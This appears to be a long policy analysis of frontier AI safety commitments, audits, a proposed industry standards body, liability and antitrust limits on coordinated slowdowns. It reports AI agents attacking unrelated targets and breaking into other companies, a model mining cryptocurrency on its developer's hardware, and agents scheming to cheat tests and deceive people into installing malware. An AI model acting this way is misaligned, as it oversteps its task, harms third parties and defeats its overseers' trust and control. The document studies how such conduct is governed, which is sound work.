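In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its safety policy. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released a model that could help someone build a weapon, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm than they otherwise would. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore allows the company to lower its safeguards in that area, on these conditions:

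- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival's model is that dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards
- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause became a focus of criticism. It can reasonably be defended, because a developer that knows it can adjust if a rival undercuts it has less to lose by promising a lot at the start. In the formula, the clause lowers *r*. It may also lower *q*, because a rival that cuts its safeguards can expect OpenAI to follow and so gains less. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of a future race can help restrain companies now. But OpenAI's threat is mild, because it has promised to stay more careful than the rival.

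The conditions also limit how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless developer at 40. The clause would let OpenAI drop to just above 40 but no lower. If every other developer had the same clause, all of them could end up just above 40, and none could start a further decline by relying on the clause. But the least careful developer sets the floor for everyone, as in Varian's weakest-link case, and that developer may have promised nothing. The second condition should prevent so large a drop, but each developer judges for itself whether a change adds meaningfully to the overall risk, and several changes that each look small could add up.

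Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its safety advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create, and the four conditions don't apply to that judgment.

### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause by June 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which models improve. Amodei argued this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face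 is a company that hosts AI models). Amodei estimated that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
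3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what others did, but did not commit to slowing down alone. The formula would predict this split. Hosting evaluators and giving them desks and laptops costs a developer some money and reduces its privacy but gives rivals little advantage, while a developer that slows down alone could lose its position.

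Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported on 12 September that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also voiced support for pacing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time. It lists domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety, but that does not settle whether antitrust law would let companies agree on speed.

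Critics doubted the motives behind the proposed slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An equal slowdown preserves everyone's relative position, so a leader that cared only about profit might well propose one. A leader that sincerely feared a catastrophe would too, so the proposal is weak evidence of either motive. OpenAI's support is slightly better evidence of a shared fear, since Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic.

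The White House accord of September 29 provides for audits but sets no limit on how fast each company develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

Gan's model suggests what audits could achieve without a limit on speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The risk would not fall further because safer development makes speed less dangerous, so developers would move more computing power into research. With the same effort on safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

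### Why weight security is an awkward case

Of the White House commitments, companies scored lowest on guarding model weights. Yet this should be the easiest practice for a developer to adopt alone, since it protects the developer's own property and gives rivals little advantage.

Secrecy probably explains part of the result, and some of the companies had little to protect. A developer that publishes its weights gains nothing by protecting them afterwards, so its *a* is close to zero.

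Developers may also spend too little on protecting their model weights, because a theft harms people other than the owner. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer $200 million in lost business and the public $2 billion in damage from cyberattacks. Controls that lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point are then worth $2 million a year to the developer and $22 million a year to the developer and the public combined. If the controls cost $5 million a year, a developer that cares only about profit won't buy them. It may still buy cheaper controls that protect its weights against a dishonest employee but not against a foreign intelligence service.

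Protecting one's own property is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer will do enough. The low score isn't evidence for or against the formula until someone measures the security itself.

### The case that safety pays

Some people in the industry think a developer can be careful without falling behind its rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety in a "race to the top". If customers prefer a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, *a* is large for the first developer to offer one, and rivals have to copy the practice to win those customers back. Anthropic's commercial lead and its top grades for safety fit this account. But Anthropic is only one company, and customers may have chosen its models for their coding ability.

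The argument has support from the economics of product safety. Askell and colleagues explain that a company with informed customers loses sales and reputation when its product causes harm, and may also face lawsuits or regulation. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that law and the market keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making them bear more of the cost of failures.

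As more companies adopt a safety practice, those that haven't could face greater legal risk. Wildeford notes that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, so a voluntary practice that becomes common can turn into the standard of reasonable care. Suppose the legal risk of not adopting rises in proportion to the share of rivals that have adopted, *x*, and reaches 40 when all of them have. The gain from adopting becomes 20 − 100(1 − *x*) + 40*x*, which is positive once *x* exceeds about 57%. Three of five rivals would then be enough, whereas the original example needed all five.

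This case is weaker for harms that customers don't notice or courts can't price. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, that many harms fall on people who never bought it, and that a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. A developer may therefore recover the cost of making its product reliable but still lose money by holding back a model that customers want.

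### Evidence that would decide between them

The dispute is largely about the size of *r* and *q* for each practice, and the sizes used in the race models are assumptions, not measurements. Sales data could help, because developers postpone models for technical reasons as well as for safety, and both kinds of delay give rivals the same chance to win customers. If customers reward caution, a developer should lose fewer of them during a delay that it has explained as a safety measure than during a technical one. Equal losses would mean that caution brings no market benefit.

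After an incident like the OpenAI-Hugging Face attacks, business customers who value safety should move to developers with better records, or at least demand lower prices from the developer at fault. If they stay on the same terms, the commercial case for safety would look weak even for widely known harms.

The behaviour of developers with poor safety records can also help show whether safety is profitable. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a safety framework in June 2026. If safety is profitable, companies like these should start to copy the leaders without government pressure. If rivalry dominates, they should copy only practices that don't slow them down.

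The length of safety tests may be the easiest thing to study. Developers who fear falling behind would likely cut testing short when a competitor is about to release a model, while developers held back only by technical difficulty would have no reason to. Release dates are public, so a researcher would need only the start and end dates of each round of testing.

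## Whether outsiders can check AI safety practices and refuse those who lack them

Researchers can tell from outside which networks sign their routes and, roughly, which ones filter out invalid routes. A router that filters refuses those routes automatically. The view that large companies set the pace depends on those companies being able to tell who lacks a practice and being willing to refuse them. They won't refuse if they would lose too much by doing so.

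AI has only rough counterparts to these tools. The pairings below are inferences:

| In routing | Closest counterpart in AI | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A signed record of who may announce a block | A published safety framework or test report | Software can check a route against the record, but a person has to interpret a report |
| A test route that filtering networks drop | An attempt to make a released model do something dangerous | It says little about training, internal use or the protection of weights |
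| A router that drops invalid routes | A customer or supplier that refuses a developer without a safety certificate | Someone has to decide each case, and may lose a valuable product or client |

Networks also lose less by refusing than AI customers do. A router that drops a false route normally still has the genuine one, so its users reach the same site. A bank that refuses a careless AI developer has to use another model, which may be worse. Dropping the false route protects the network's own users, whereas much of the harm from a careless developer may fall on people who never dealt with the bank.

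### What each kind of check can establish

The weakest check is a developer's own account of what it does. It has some value, because employees, journalists and sometimes courts can compare it with the developer's conduct. But an honest developer can still be wrong. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic searched its logs and first learned of its models' break-ins at other companies. The earliest dated from April, as CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* points out. An honest report from Anthropic in June would have listed none of the break-ins, even though its logs already contained evidence of the earliest one.

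Published model documentation allows more checking, since outsiders can test parts of it against the released model. Suppose a developer writes that its model refuses to help with a certain kind of cyberattack. If a researcher makes 1,000 varied attempts and none succeeds, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. A million such requests a year could still produce up to about 3,000 successes. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble those of real attackers, who adapt. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that public information rarely gives exact test conditions, and that readers can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

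A developer can invite outside testers to look for dangers before release. If they get a model to produce a working attack, they have shown that the capability exists. Failing to produce one is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because more time or a better method might have succeeded. Testers also get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such tests.

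Several proposals from September 2026 would give testers deeper access. Amodei offered to host evaluators at Anthropic, where they could see what happens between releases. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called for leading American and Chinese developers to test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to set measurement standards and make the company fix what the testers find.

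An independent audit covers the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a developer's claims against confidential evidence, such as training records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. This would reach the protection of model weights, which both the study of the White House commitments and the AI Safety Index were unable to assess properly. The paper sets out four levels of assurance:

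- **Level 1** is the best that anyone does now. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about one particular system.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more confidential information and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

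A customer that demanded an audit certificate today would therefore still depend largely on the developer's honesty. The certificate could also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring between audits and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the company under audit usually pays them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they would gain from wider auditing, but they also know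 what access developers allow. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires annual independent audits of the most advanced developers, and that California will bar unregistered auditors.

A government inspector, unlike an invited tester or hired auditor, can be given the power to demand evidence from an unwilling company. The Pentagon already stations staff inside weapons manufacturers' plants to oversee the work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI developers, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would first publish a scale of hazard levels, with safeguards for each. But inspectors with access would still need to know what to measure. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that there is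 no settled science of testing advanced models and that the people able to do it increasingly work for private companies. Developers agreed voluntarily to the tests by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, so those tests are not inspections in this sense.

### The proposed standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would do much of this checking. Developers would submit their most advanced models to it up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the United States. The organisation could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

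Demis Hassabis modeled his proposed AI watchdog on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. A firm generally has to belong to FINRA to sell securities to the American public, so expulsion can end its business. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a body that would also have worked under government oversight. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

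The White House considered the idea and drafted an executive order, but the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

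The three companies had started discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported the next day. By 24 September they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

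SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and turn the developers' earlier pledges into specific standards. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add their own.

SAFA's standards would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, and Stan notes that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. SAFA would thus depend on industry money, as FINRA does, but lack the compulsory membership and public supervisor that give FINRA its power. It would also start with the three developers that already had the best grades in the AI Safety Index. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments,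 though the standards might cover them later.

The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The danger to smaller developers is real, because requiring an expensive test before each release costs them a larger share of their revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests letting companies pay for shared testing tools but funding the writing of standards only with money from outside the industry.

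The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors, so a body that certifies them would have work to do. But the three companies had not announced SAFA's launch by early December 2026.

### Industry bodies that inspected their members

An industry can inspect itself with some success. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) find in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in AI too.

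American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, who can see how their plants compare.

Private reports had little effect on members of MANRS, but INPO's grades have more effect because others can act on them. The industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums, and the federal regulator can shut a plant. INPO's warnings alone were not always enough. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator closed it in 1987, after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

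Two other conditions helped. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each utility wanted the others inspected. Most utilities were also regional monopolies, so a utility that closed a plant for repairs didn't lose customers to a rival. In the formula used earlier for AI developers, the utilities' *r*, the ground a company loses by acting alone, was close to zero. AI developers may also fear the public's reaction to a disaster, but they compete hard for customers.

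Airlines are a better match in that they compete too. Their trade association, IATA, makes a regular safety audit a condition of membership. Airlines also sell seats on one another's flights, and many want to see an audit first, so an airline that fails one can lose business. Governments license airlines, and European law requires airlines to report safety incidents. But aircraft inspectors know fairly well what to look for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that AI capabilities change quickly, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

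### Who could refuse a developer

The large cloud companies have the most direct leverage over AI developers, because few others can rent out enough computing power to train an advanced model. They can also see some of what happens on their machines. Alibaba, for instance, learned from its cloud firewall that one of its models was using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. But cloud companies have a strong interest in keeping these customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google also competes with the developers it would be judging. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, saying Parler had failed to remove violent posts, but Parler was a small customer. No cloud company is known to have cut off a leading AI developer for lacking a safety practice.

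App stores can change a company's behaviour by refusing to carry its app. Apple removed Parler from its store in January 2021 and let it back after it tightened its moderation. An AI developer would mind losing its phone app, but its website would still work and its business customers would hardly notice. Apple and Google would also lose some revenue by removing a popular AI app, because they take a share of subscriptions sold through their stores.

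Large business customers already turn away some suppliers. Many ask software companies for an independent report on how they protect data, and the leading AI developers have obtained such reports. This requirement protects the customer's own data, but a customer has much less reason to insist on tests of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons, which mostly threaten other people.

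Governments are more promising customers than companies because they have a duty to the public. CircleID's article suggests that they could buy only AI services that meet a minimum standard, much as the large email providers got senders to adopt authentication by refusing mail that lacked it. Its author has written a technical standard of this kind, so he has an interest in the idea. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend audit requirements in public contracts, with stricter ones for health and defence.

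The comparison with email has limits. The large email providers controlled access to a huge number of mailboxes, while the Pentagon has less leverage over AI developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring in commercial AI, which is little next to the billions that leading developers earn. The proposal also notes that AI doesn't have to pass the kind of safety reviews and independent tests that the Pentagon requires for new weapons. In the best-known American case, in which Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, the government used its buying power against a safeguard.

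Insurers have less of a conflict, since they save money when accidents become rarer. They can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, as in nuclear power. But an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, a policy pays up to $500 million and there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. A testing programme that halved the chance would prevent 0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million of expected damage a year, but would save the insurer only 0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million. If the programme cost $10 million a year, the insurer would lose money by offering a discount large enough to cover it.

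Nuclear power has the same gap. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American law caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. Insurers may not cover AI risks at all. Some have asked regulators about excluding these risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to buy from advanced AI developers only if they have explicit cover for AI risks.

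### Few developers and no shared network

A sceptic can object that refusal works on the internet because a network has to exchange routes with others to be online at all, whereas an AI developer can sell to the public even if every rival refuses to deal with it. Customers also have fewer alternatives in AI. Chrome could put a warning on an unencrypted shop because its users had thousands of others to choose from, but a company that wants an advanced model has perhaps half a dozen serious suppliers. If none of them has a certain safeguard, a buyer that insists on it has to go without an advanced model.

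The usual reply is that AI developers are easier to watch than the internet's many networks because there are few of them. The AI Safety Index covers nine, so placing ten resident examiners at each would take 90 people, fewer than many banks employ to check their own compliance. Researchers have to infer from outside which networks filter, but resident examiners could read a developer's test results and talk to its staff.

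This is a good reply about checking, but it doesn't solve the problem of refusal. Having few rivals gives each developer more power over its customers, and if a developer publishes its weights, outsiders can't stop people who have already downloaded them from using the model. Having few developers does make it easier for a single authority to decide who may release a model. Hassabis's original plan relied on this, since it would eventually have required developers to pass the review before deploying a model in the United States. SAFA can't impose that requirement on a company that declines to join.

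## When AI safety commitments need the force of law

A law binds even developers that decline to join a standards body. In September 2026 the White House still preferred self-policing, although the European Union and several American states had already imposed legal duties on AI developers. The four views of slow adoption have different implications for whether a law would help. A law that binds all developers would help if they hold back because others get the benefit, but it could require the wrong thing if they hold back because the work is hard and nobody is sure how to do it.

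### The case for staying voluntary

President Trump's reasons are practical. Duball reports that he told journalists it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse them. Under this approach, existing law punishes misuse and developers look after the safety of their own models.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has made a fuller case for light regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, says the White House accord is a positive step in many ways but leaves questions open. Elsewhere Londono warns that rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understands its benefits, and that a government that abandons its light touch now would probably enact even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive.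 Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would limit new oversight to clear market failures that affect AI adoption and research, and to cases where legal uncertainty prevents important development.

Tomkowitz (2026) told New York's city council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, that standards should come before enforcement because a company can't estimate the cost of rules that nobody has written yet.

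Some evidence supports the worry that rules can become outdated. The US Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that the standards no longer applied to them. AI rules could go out of date much faster.

None of this justifies secrecy. In *Cato's Londoño*, a Cato Institute press notice, the same analyst predicts that a voluntary testing framework won't reassure anyone if it stays unpublished.

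### The case for duties

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that AI developers are making unsafe decisions under competitive pressure and that the American people bear the consequences. He therefore wants legal liability as well as regulation.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) makes a similar argument, citing recent incidents in which AI agents schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. If researchers can't reliably prevent this, the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI write, much of the digital infrastructure that society depends on is at risk.

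Another argument for legal force is that a company can take back a promise, as four leading developers did when they weakened their commitments to pause. A company under pressure may also neglect a promise without changing its wording. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that executives had called for faster testing.

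The AI developer OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the White House accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Laws can lapse too, though no developer can drop one by itself. Congress let the authority for the chemical plant rules expire in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

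### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and to give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

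A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code turns a version of the promise to pause into a commitment a regulator can examine. Signatories choose what level of risk they will accept, but they must define it in advance and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

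California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. A developer therefore breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but the law lets it weaken the framework if it publishes the change and explains why. The law thus makes the retreat from pause promises more visible but does not prevent it.

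Most of the 2023 promises to the White House now have some legal counterpart:

| Promise in 2023 | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Required for models with systemic risk | Developer must assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary |
| Public reports on models | Mostly reports to regulators and business customers | Public report with each new model |
| Securing model weights | Adequate cybersecurity required | Framework must cover it |
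| Sharing information about risks | Serious incidents go to the Commission | Serious incidents go to the state, normally within 15 days |
| Marking AI-made content | Required | Required by a separate law |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | No | No, but employees who report dangers have protection |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois goes further than either state on verification by requiring yearly independent audits.

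The size of the penalty matters most for practices that make a developer lose its lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer with a turnover of $40 billion would earn an extra $300 million by skipping three months of required tests. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. The EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion. If the developer expects a one-in-four chance of getting caught and paying the full amount, the expected fine is $300 million, equal to the gain. A regulator that rarely inspects would need either a larger fine or the power to take the model off the market, a power the European Commission has.

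There is no comparable federal law. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes how, within a few days in early June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published its blueprint, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. The Trump administration also has a legislative framework that would set one national baseline in place of fifty state regimes. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* supports that aim but says the framework gives few details and doubts that Congress will ever enact all of it.

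By the end of September, Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, but Duball writes that President Trump continues to oppose legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation, even where governments agree on the broad outline.

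General law also applies to AI developers. Duball describes a California class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking a state computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident. Before it went public, Anthropic warned investors that it could face significant and unpredictable legal claims. Such suits can make a developer more careful, but they come after the harm.

### What makes a compliance regime work

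Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how the United States had got other industries to adopt security standards. They compared the rules for chemical plants, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and government contractors, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity. They found four elements that every regime needs:

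1. **Leadership and capacity:** someone with the authority, money and expertise to run it.
2. **Requirements:** a clear statement of what companies must do.
3. **Verification:** audits, inspections or reports that show whether they do it.
4. **Enforcement:** penalties, or the loss of a benefit.

Rules leave gaps when their requirements, verification or enforcement are weak. The office that enforces the privacy of American health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches rose sharply. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools that check merchants missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates. The White House accord's outside auditors provide some verification, but its requirements are general and it has no enforcement.

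Electricity shows how voluntary standards can become law. After a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power, the industry set up a council that wrote voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the council asked for legal powers. Congress granted those powers only in 2005, 40 years after the first blackout and two years after a second that was the largest in the grid's history. The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator approves and enforces them. This arrangement has drawbacks, and one review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards left out some recognised best practices.

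Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance regimes for AI and a fourth option in which companies regulate themselves with government help. The ratings below are theirs, but they studied only security, so the last column is an inference from the earlier comparison of who gains from each practice.

| Approach | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Practice it seems to suit |
|---|---|---|---|
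| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Guarding weights against foreign states; holding back a dangerous model |
| Approval to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Safeguards on agents that handle official data |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Low | Common formats for test reports and for marking AI-made content |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Sharing warnings about attacks |

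Holding back a model belongs in the first row because the other approaches offer developers too little in return. A developer that loses a certificate or a government contract can still sell to everyone else, and an early release may be worth more than either.

Because companies publish so little data, Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes produce the best security, and their ratings are informed judgments rather than measurements. They also warn that strict rules may favour large developers over small ones and give an advantage to foreign competitors who don't have to follow them. They conclude that policymakers who think AI could cause a catastrophe have reason to choose the first approach, while those who see less risk may prefer a lighter one.

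### When competitors need permission to cooperate

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. An agreement to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like such a restriction, whatever the motive.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue the companies agreed to slow down when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly backed the essay on the day it appeared. They say the agreement would make subscriptions less valuable, and they hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The obvious difficulty for them is that the leaders could publicly support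 the idea without agreeing to carry it out.

Amodei had foreseen the problem. His essay asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Washington's response was mostly hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei had requested in his essay. But the idea had some support in Congress, where senators at one point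 secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Most antitrust experts who responded to a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that courts can already tell useful cooperation from a cartel, but that guidance would help. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies beforehand whether it intends to challenge their plan. The government is also revising its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust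 Debate*).

In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to protect public safety. One expert said the decision arguably stops officials and judges from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. Another recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out rivals.

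Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let developers share incident reports or agree on test methods, since they could still compete freely. A joint refusal to deal with careless developers, like the proposal that MANRS members treat outsiders' routes as suspect, carries more antitrust risk because it can look like a boycott. A joint limit on the speed of development carries the most risk, and a letter from the Justice Department wouldn't remove it, because the letter would commit only the department and private customers could still sue.

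A statute avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. The subscribers suing the four companies say they don't object to those companies asking for regulation. Developers may therefore need a law to slow down, even if all of them want to.

### Foreign developers and open models

The EU act covers any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it has its headquarters, so it applies to Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI. A developer can avoid the act by staying out of Europe, but it would give up a large market. California can likewise regulate companies that want to do business there, though most of the duties in its law don't apply to a developer with a powerful model and little revenue.

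Open-weight models are harder to regulate. The EU AI Act exempts some of them from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Requiring developers to test an open model before release can still work, but requiring them to withdraw a dangerous one afterwards mostly can't, because people keep their copies and anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards.

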